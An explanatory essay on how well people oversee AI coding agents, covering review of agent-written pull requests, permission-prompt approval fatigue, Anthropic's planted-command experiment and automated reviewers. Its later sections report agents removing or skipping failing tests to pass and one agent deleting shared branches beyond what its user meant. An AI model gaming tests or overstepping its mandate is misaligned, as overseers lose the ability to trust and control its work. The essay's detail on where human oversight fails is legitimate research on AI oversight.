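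Rewards can reduce the effect of prevalence but not remove it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) compared equal and unequal rewards for finding different targets. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal, but prevalence influenced them more than reward did when the two conflicted. Paying a reviewer to find rare faults might therefore help, but she would probably still look hardest for the common ones. Other experiments test accountability, which may work differently from pay.

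Making targets less rare has worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. Some saw 50 extra displays scattered among the real ones, each containing a T and followed by feedback. Others saw their extra displays in a single batch, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms did not rise. However, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of common targets, did increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

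The extra displays are much like the seeded errors an employer might use to measure a reviewer's catch rate. In further experiments, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that it depended on how often people saw that particular kind of target. Seeding many errors could therefore raise the catch rate that the employer is trying to measure. If the employer seeds broken tests and then stops, the measured rate may overstate how many the reviewer catches in ordinary weeks. It may also be a poor guide to how well the reviewer catches stolen passwords.

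### How detection declines over a watch

A separate problem is that people notice less when they monitor for a long time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and researchers have since found it in other monitoring work, including the detection of computer intrusions.

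Mackworth's watchers had no second task, so giving reviewers nothing else to do would not prevent the decline. A moderator who checks posts all day could be more exposed to it than a developer who looks at a command every few minutes. Other work may relieve the developer's monotony, but in the 1993 experiment any such benefit was far smaller than the harm from having two other tasks. Performance also doesn't always get worse with time. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, people responded faster to the second failure. Field data would be needed to show whether catch rates fall during a coding session.

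### Checking AI output under time pressure

Cockpit gauges and hidden letters are much simpler than an AI agent's work, which a reviewer has to understand before she can judge it. Dissanayake and colleagues' study of agent users gives some idea of what happens when time is short. Participants said they prioritised finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. Many had chosen to check less because the stakes were low or they wanted to attend to something else. But one said that, when very busy, they might stop thinking about what they were doing without realising it. Several noticed they had been paying too little attention only when an output surprised them.

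These are recollections, so they cannot be used to measure how many errors people missed because of the pressure, or to separate the effect of having too little time from the effect of the distraction that came with it.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer, including time to consult the sample solution. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. All the groups had the same time limit, so the workshops do not show how much an hour would have helped.

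*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests that extra time may not be enough. In three studies, people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An employer who saw only the time savings might raise the quota, even though reviewers were catching no more errors.

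### Is complacency an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue in *Human factors and folk models* that the word "complacency" explains nothing. It is their main example of a *folk model*, an everyday idea that researchers treat as a scientific one. They say that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could refute them, and that people too easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. For example, an accident investigator can infer that a pilot was complacent because he missed a warning, then cite complacency as the reason he missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than guess at their states of mind.

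Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the related concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). They argued that researchers can measure each one separately from performance, using behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and that evidence can refute claims about them. The abstract of their reply does not mention complacency, so it defends that concept at most indirectly.

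The objection is strongest against accident reports. It is much weaker against the 1993 experiment, because the researchers varied the number of tasks and the pattern of reliability and counted the failures people caught. Those results don't depend on the concept of "complacency". But a low catch rate alone cannot show that participants were too trusting. Researchers would also need a separate measure, such as how often people looked at the gauges, and a standard for how often they should have looked.

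Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and complacency* that even someone who divides her attention as well as possible will miss some faults, because she cannot look everywhere at once.

The best amount of checking depends on how long it takes and what harm it prevents. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, reading a command takes 30 seconds, and the developer recognises 80% of the harmful ones she reads. She would spend about eight hours reading 1,000 commands and catch 0.8 harmful ones on average, which is a little over ten hours per catch. She is right to work on the payments page instead if the typical harm is a broken test that takes 20 minutes to fix, but she should keep reading if it is the loss of customer records.

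Vigilance also has drawbacks. Prinzel's own study found that confidence in one's ability to monitor reduced the potential for complacency, but also limited how people used automation to manage their workload. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue more generally that systems depend on people varying how they work, because no design covers every situation. They also repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that organisations install automation because it is more reliable than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it works.

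The behavior of participants in the 1993 experiment is harder to defend as a sensible response to a reliable machine. One group's monitor missed nearly half of all malfunctions throughout, yet that group did as badly as the group with the better monitor. If people had matched their checking to the machine's error rate, the first group would have watched it much more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. One possible reason is that people judge a machine partly by the failures they notice, so those who rarely look may never learn how bad it is. The developer could make the same mistake with her agent if its bad commands cause no visible trouble for months.

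## How well do developers review AI-written code?

When the payments page is ready, a colleague usually has to look at the code before it goes live. The developer opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code that is reviewed before it is merged. She or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines, comment on particular ones, and then accept the change, reject it or wait for another version. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a lightweight successor to code inspection, an older procedure with formal meetings and assigned roles.

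*Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes developers who sent a change to several reviewers and committed it as soon as one had approved, provided that the developer or that reviewer was an official owner of the code. If a bug turned up later, engineers commonly traced it to the change responsible and commented on the original review, so the reviewers found out what they had missed. Developers get much less feedback on the commands they approve for their AI agents.

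A pull request written by an agent should get two human checks, one from the developer who ran the agent and one from the reviewer, but each may count on the other to catch problems. Newman and colleagues' interviewees described developers who sent out whatever the agent had produced and relied on their colleagues to find the problems. When one reviewer asked a developer why he had written something a certain way, the developer said that the AI had done it and he had left it like that.

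### Does reviewing count?

Developers who review their colleagues' code also have their own features to deliver. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company (three of the four authors work at Microsoft). The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on it. One interviewee said developers kept asking, "When do I do my own work?"

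Interviewees said performance reviews may give more weight to numbers such as three merged pull requests a week. Only 27% of the survey respondents who answered the question had seen management encourage or reward reviewing. So the author gets visible credit for a merged change, while a reviewer who finds a fault has mainly delayed a colleague. One interviewee said of authors, "They want an approval, they don't want a review." This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the employer measures production but not checking.

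Reviewers also benefit from reviewing code. One interviewee called it his main way of understanding what was happening in the product, and was reluctant to automate it for that reason. But some of these benefits seem to be shrinking. In the survey, 62% agreed that reviews now felt less like mentoring (19% disagreed), and 50% found them less useful for learning new ways to code (28% disagreed). Some reviewers now suspect that the code's author will just paste their comments into an agent. If people used to review carefully partly because they liked teaching colleagues, they may become less careful even if their employers don't change any rewards.

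### Reviews before coding agents

Developers skimmed each other's code before AI agents started writing code. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that senior developers at some companies accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process".

Software that gets less review tends to have more bugs. McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects and found more defects after release where fewer changes had been reviewed or fewer people had taken part in review. Doğan reports that Thompson and Wagner, in a study of 3,126 GitHub projects, linked wider review to fewer later issues and security bugs. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises related findings. Kononenko and colleagues linked reviewers' workload and experience to the quality of their reviews. Bosu and colleagues found that a smaller share of review comments were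 useful when a change touched more files. Thongtanunam and colleagues found that a module's defects after release were strongly related to the share of its reviewers who had no expertise in it.

These are all correlations. A team in a hurry may write worse code and also review it less, so we can't tell from these studies how many defects a better review would have caught. Reviewers also spend much of their effort on problems that make code harder to understand or change but don't affect what it visibly does. According to Mäntylä and Lassenius, whom Farrag also cites, most of the defects that reviewers find are of this kind.

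*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) tried to measure superficial reviewing directly. (LGTM stands for "looks good to me", and programmers call a sign of trouble a *smell*.) In five large software projects, 64.7% of the pull requests had reviews without a comment. The researchers read a sample by hand and judged superficial reviews to be 3.5 times as common among those without comments. Pull request authors were also more likely to make further changes after an approval without comments, and the reviewer may never have seen those changes.

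But a reviewer who leaves no comments isn't necessarily careless, since a careful reviewer may find nothing wrong. The study also found no significant difference in how often people reopened the issues that the pull requests were meant to resolve. Perhaps the silent reviews did little harm, or perhaps reopened issues are a poor measure of harm. For example, if a new payments page has a security hole, people won't necessarily reopen the issue that requested the page.

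Silent approval seems to have become more common since then. *The State of Code Review 2026* (Reviewsaur, 2026) analysed 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories (a repository is a project's shared store of code). Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the code they approve, so it has an interest in the result. It found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same repositories, that share had been flat before early 2022 and has risen by 8.5 percentage points since. The typical pull request grew from 85 to 124 lines. In 509 cases, or about one for every 150 pull requests, the approval came sooner than anyone could have read the change, so most silent approvals were slow enough for someone to have read the code.

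### What a count of comments shows

On 9 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic debuts extremely efficient but pricey code checking tool for developers*, 2026), Anthropic launched a product in which a team of AI agents reviews each pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year. It also reported that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using the system on its own code. The agents cannot approve a pull request, so a person still makes that decision.

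The volume of code has kept growing. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's production code and that engineers were merging roughly eight times as much code as before, according to Ready Thoughts' *the human review step is not optional* (2026).

The 16% is the share of pull requests that get comments. It depends on how many have problems, how many of those problems reviewers notice, and how many they mention, so it isn't a catch rate. Suppose reviewers comment on 160 of 1,000 pull requests, and each comment identifies a real fault. They caught every faulty pull request if only those 160 had faults, but about 30% if 540 did.

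Anthropic's other figures allow a rough guess at which case is closer to the truth. Its engineers marked less than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect. If nearly all the findings were real, and the pull requests were much the same before and after the AI was introduced, then at least about 54% contained something worth a comment. Without the AI, people had commented on 16%, so they commented on at most about 30% (16/54) of the pull requests that deserved it.

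That estimate could easily be wrong. Engineers may ignore an incorrect finding without marking it, and the AI may mention small flaws that a person would notice but not mention. A reviewer can also comment on a badly named variable and miss the security hole below it, so a pull request with a comment may still contain a missed error.

The rise to 54% is even weaker evidence about the human reviewers. The AI posts its findings as comments, so the share would have gone up even if the engineers had read no more than before. To measure the engineers' catch rate, Anthropic would have to seed errors into pull requests or trace faults in released code back to the people who approved that code, and the announcement reports neither.

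### Are agents' pull requests worse?

Reviewers would have more to catch if agents wrote worse code than people, but the evidence is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents with a matched set written by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers later reverted, or undid, 11.5% of the human pull requests, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin. Overall, the agents' code was less likely than human code to contain warning signs of security problems, such as a password written into the program.

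Reverts are a better measure than comments because they happen when something has gone wrong, but someone has to notice the problem first. A low revert rate may also mean that people gave the agent easy work. Agents have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the comparison between products is out of date, but it does show that "written by AI" was a poor guide to how much scrutiny a change needed.

Agents may be more likely than people to leave faults that are hard to see in the changed lines. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much pull requests duplicated code the project already had. They converted each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, then compared each new function with the existing ones. A pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match, so higher scores mean more duplication. Across 617 pull requests to crewAI,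 an open-source project, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Conventional measures of the code's size and complexity differed little between the two groups. Duplicated code works at first, but later someone may fix a bug in one copy without knowing about the other.

The researchers also used a program to classify the emotions in review comments from 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI-written code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant. Their evidence is weak, because they did not check whether reviewers of the duplicated code had pointed out the duplication. Reviewers may instead just see less reason to get angry at an agent. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's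 how to review them* cites the study as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, but the researchers did not measure that.

Farrag describes a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones. In both groups, the median pull request had no comments on specific lines. Yet projects also accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones. Watanabe and colleagues found this for Claude Code even when they compared its pull requests with human ones from the same authors and projects.

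Agent pull requests can receive fewer comments and still be rejected more often, because a rejection need not involve much reading. Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they did not pass automated checks. A low approval rate therefore doesn't prove careful review any more than a high one does.

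Reviewers inside companies seem to be objecting more often. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, analysed records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Cross (2026) reports in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* that at firms using coding agents, review time rose by 49% and formal requests for changes nearly doubled from 13%.

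This counts against the idea that reviewers have given up and approve everything, but it does not mean that they catch a larger share of the faults. If faulty changes tripled while requests for changes doubled, the catch rate would have fallen. The longer review time is ambiguous too, since such records usually include the time a pull request waits for someone to open it.

### Why reviewers read less than they want to

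In a survey from July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues asked how often reviewers ran into various problems and whether these had become more or less common since AI began helping to write the code.

| Reviewers' experience | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
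| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

About a third of respondents reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. This suggests they lacked time more than they lacked interest, although few people will admit in a survey that they don't care. On other questions, 56% said reviewing drained them more than before, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. The survey had a response rate of 9%, and people fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

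Reviewers are short of time partly because of their incentives. A reviewer with ten pull requests waiting could read them all properly if she put off her own feature until next week, but her employer would notice the delay.

Code authors' incentives also matter, but a model of a single worker dividing her own hours leaves them out. A developer can now produce a pull request in minutes, but her colleague may need an hour to review it. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, call this a *tragedy of the commons*: each person gains by using a shared resource, here reviewers' attention, while everyone shares the loss, until too little is left. They analysed 1,154 posts on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News. One poster said their team received 30 pull requests a day and had six reviewers. Others said that code authors were using them to find the problems in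 AI output, so that the authors could paste the reviewers' findings into their next prompt.

Baltes and colleagues searched for the phrase "ai slop", so the posts they found, which are from 2025, came mostly from people who were already annoyed. The researchers state that their counts do not show how common the complaints are. Still, some projects have acted on such complaints. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) reports that *curl*, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reporting security flaws in January 2026, after a flood of plausible but unfounded AI-written submissions.

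If this account is right, rewarding reviewers for careful work would solve only part of the problem, because authors could keep sending them more code. Survey respondents at Newman and colleagues' company seem to agree. When asked which two measures had helped most, 27% chose expecting authors to review their own changes first, and only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to reviewing.

The pressure to approve also increases as other steps speed up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing software, because people remain a bottleneck at the later steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means firms can't easily replace scarce human work with more AI. A manager who has paid for AI tools and seen few extra releases has an obvious reason to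 hurry the reviewer.

### Can tests and AI reviewers replace human reading?

Some companies have concluded that people should stop reading most code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." But guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, require human review of every pull request. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, takes a more moderate view in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), suggesting that companies may have always used code review to solve the wrong problems.

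The best argument for reviewing less code is that much review accomplishes nothing. Voss, in *The Merge Is the Signature*, gives the example of a minor update to third-party software. If the tests pass, merging it automatically is better than waiting six weeks for a person who would not have read it anyway. Voss objects only to records that make the automatic merge look like a human judgement.

Automated tests suit such cases well because they need no one's attention and are not subject to fatigue. But they check only what somebody thought to test, and an agent may be able to change them, so they reduce the reading only if someone protects them. GitHub warns that some agents remove or skip failing tests in order to pass, and it advises reviewers to look at changes to the tests first.

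GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews on its site involve an agent. AI reviewers can find faults that nobody wrote a test for. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but its AI reviewer noticed that the change would have broken the service's login system. The engineer said they would not have caught it.

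That case is also a reason not to treat short changes as trivial. Anthropic's AI reviewer raised an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those under 50. That works out to fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines on the large ones and more than 10 on the small ones. The AI may miss more in large changes, but these figures don't suggest that a line in a small change is safer. A spelling correction in a help page deserves quick approval because of what it affects, but a one-line change to a login system needs closer review.

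How much human work AI reviewers save is less clear. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But those who used AI had slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues are more likely to turn to AI. More than half (54%) said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

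Developers also act on AI comments less often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that conversations in which people reviewed human-written code led to related changes more often than conversations involving AI agents. One reason may be that human reviewers know things about the project that are not in the change. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, probably an underestimate because the method misses many references. In one example, an agent edited documentation, and a reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent had not touched. An AI reviewer could learn such things if someone wrote them down, and some teams now do.

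The larger danger is that people stop reading once an AI has commented. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. In 75% to 95% of the reviews that an AI agent started or that involved several agents, the agents took over the inspection and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case, the person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change.

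In many of the projects, these reviews reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone, but they were no better on the researchers' measures of quality. Those measures are crude because they count warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or long delays, rather than faults in the code. Most of the increase came from one warning sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI that reviews everything will nearly always trigger it, so the study does not show that AI reviewers let more faults through. It does show that people did little visible checking of their own.

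That may be a sensible division of labour if the AI is thorough, or it may be automation bias. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of reviewers worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

Relying on an AI reviewer is riskier if it shares the writer's blind spots. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed by the publication LeadDev said their organisations used coding agents to review code that those same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. One user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* objected that having Claude review what Claude wrote fails even a minimum safety standard. A second look by the same model can find mistakes, just as an author can find her own by rereading, so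 the objection goes too far. But if the model misunderstood what the payments page was for, it may well misunderstand again when it reviews the code.

### Saving human review for risky changes

Some AI companies now use software to decide which work needs human review. Anthropic puts projects through a security review before coding begins. Once Anthropic was confident that Claude could judge risk accurately, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch low-risk.

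Meta describes a system for individual code changes in more detail in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that the average change by a human developer had more than doubled in length over a year, while each developer submitted 51% more changes. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

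Meta's system, RADAR, puts each change through a series of checks, starting with its source. An AI tool that makes one particular kind of edit, such as deleting unused code, qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and developers have rarely reverted or rejected them. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. For approved AI tools, the lowest-risk half of changes can continue. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% can by default, and some code is excluded altogether, including code subject to financial-reporting rules. Next, an AI reviewer checks whether everything in the change belongs to a list of safe categories, and its confidence rating must be at least 8 out of 10. After further automated checks, the system can merge the change, while riskier changes go to human reviewers.

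RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as others, and those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, which would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. In Meta's example, its risk model can flag 10% of changes and include 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if every change got the same review. To find out whether the AI reviewer catches more than a person would, Meta would have to send a random sample of the low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

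In the same example, the other 40% of the dangerous changes are among those the model rated safer, so catching them depends on the later checks.

Sorting could also help human reviewers notice more faults. In the visual search experiments, people missed fewer targets when targets were common, and faults should be more common among the changes that remain after the routine ones are removed. But those changes are also likely to be harder to understand, so review hours probably won't fall as much as the number of reviews.

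## How carefully do people approve the actions of AI agents?

Before a colleague reviews the payments page, the developer has already approved much of the agent's work, one action at a time. The agent can read and search files without her approval, but most other actions bring up a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project.

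Each approval prompt gives the reviewer little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands rather than their effects on the user's files. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the reviewer would have to open the script to know what it does.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and surveyed 115. One interviewee thought answering the prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions.

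### One dangerous command each

To test how carefully people approve an AI agent's actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, Claude Code's automatic review.

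The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The other cells of this table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
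| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where auto mode failed.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment, but its earlier tests suggest that auto mode did not simply block everything. In those tests, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so it caught a slightly smaller share of real mistakes than of the planted commands.

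Judging the testers' performance also requires knowing how often they refused harmless commands. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts, and someone who refused 3% at random would stop about 3% of the dangerous ones. The testers let through more than six in seven dangerous commands, which is still noticeably better than chance if they refused prompts about as often as ordinary users do.

### How much of this is fatigue?

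Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The decline among testers looks like approval fatigue. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

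But about 83% of testers missed the command even early on. If nobody had tired, the catch rate would still have been only about 17%, so shorter sessions or more breaks could not have fixed most of the problem. The size of the decline is uncertain because Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

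Weak incentives and divided attention could both explain the early misses. The vendor had hired the testers for a coding study and had not told them that approvals counted, so they had good reason to concentrate on the code. A developer whose manager judges her on features is in a similar position. Time pressure may have mattered less, since Anthropic mentions no limit on testers' response time, although some may have wanted to finish early. In ordinary work, time is often short. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything.

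The 13.6% figure probably understates how often people stop dangerous commands in their own work, which limits what the study shows about side duties. The testers were not working in their own code, so they lost nothing by approving a disastrous command. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers also know their own projects and may notice when a command does not belong there.

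The other limitation, which is more serious for the question of side duties, is that Anthropic had no group whose only task was to review the prompts. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the failure came from having code to write. Some testers might not have recognised the command as dangerous even with nothing else to do. In the 1993 flight simulation, people caught nearly all the failures when they had no other task, but reading a gauge is easier than reading a command.

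Another experiment comes closest to supplying the missing group. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers only to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's study.

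That difference fits the idea that having a second task causes many of the misses, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, whereas each tester faced one dangerous command in a whole session, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The volunteers also made too few decisions to get tired. But their task was harder in one respect, because the conventional prompt did not show the earlier steps that made most of the unsafe requests unsafe. A better test would give a second group of testers the same commands, with dangerous ones just as rare, but no code to write.

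### Why do people reject plans but approve commands?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. It also notes that many have stopped reading prompts altogether, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in a mode that skips nearly all of them.

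People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them. The developer might see a hundred commands in a morning but only one plan. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that the number of requests matters, but an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) does not support this explanation. People from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group had to approve every action. For another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten.

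The group with fewer prompts stopped 54% of the unrequested actions and the group with all 18 stopped 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. Filtering had also made unrequested actions a larger share of the first group's prompts, which should have helped that group catch them. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so Yan's result does not show what would happen if a developer's prompts fell from 200 a day to 20.

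The stakes and the effort of saying no may matter more. A bad plan can waste an afternoon of the developer's own time, which gives her a reason to read it even if her employer never checks. Rejecting a plan is also easy. Anthropic's documentation lists the option as "No, keep planning", and she can tell the agent what to change, whereas a plain no to a command ends the agent's turn. People do say they respond to risk, with 77% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents reporting that they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

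Plans are also easier to read because they describe the work in ordinary language, whereas a typical approval prompt shows one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approval requests show the most information for plans and file edits and the least for single commands, which account for most requests in commercial products.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw the exact action, the user's original instructions, the relevant history and a sentence stating the combined effect stopped 76% of unsafe requests, compared with 45% for the group with the conventional prompt. They also refused 14% of safe requests instead of 8%. In signal detection terms, they were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (d′ was about 1.8 instead of 1.3) and less reluctant to refuse (c was about 0.2 instead of 0.8). But their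 median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, so a developer with 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

Or perhaps people read plans and commands equally carefully, and plans need changing more often. Suppose that users catch 75% of whatever deserves refusal and never refuse anything else. If 52% of plans needed changing and 4% of commands deserved refusal, users would reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands while taking the same care with both. This is quite plausible, because a safe plan may still not be what the user had in mind.

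The 39% therefore shows that people are willing to disagree with an agent, but not that they are good at finding faults in its plans. Measuring that skill would require a study in which the same users judge both plans and commands with deliberately planted errors.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied what had gone wrong in actual use, using sessions collected from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on.

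Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These sessions come from people's own projects, unlike those in the experiment with testers, and they show that some harmful actions get past manual approval in practice. But users weren't randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is more dangerous, even if the people doing it are careful.

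Both percentages also exclude sessions that the safety systems did not flag. If those systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto-mode figure would fall without any improvement in safety. The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode is at least as safe as manual approval, but it cannot show how much of the harm occurred because approval was a side duty.

### How people decide when to check

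People often choose to approve an agent's actions without checking them carefully. In interviews with Dissanayake and colleagues, people said they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short, and one stopped examining the agent's work after it had done well several times. Another called careless approval "more of a discipline problem" than a failure to notice.

Adjusting effort to the stakes is sensible if people can tell what the stakes are. People usually judge the stakes by the task, but the danger may lie in a single action. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone who saw this as a tidying job would have had little reason to read the command.

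Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people each do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants had no other project to work on, and before handing over the code they could inspect it, run it or question the agent.

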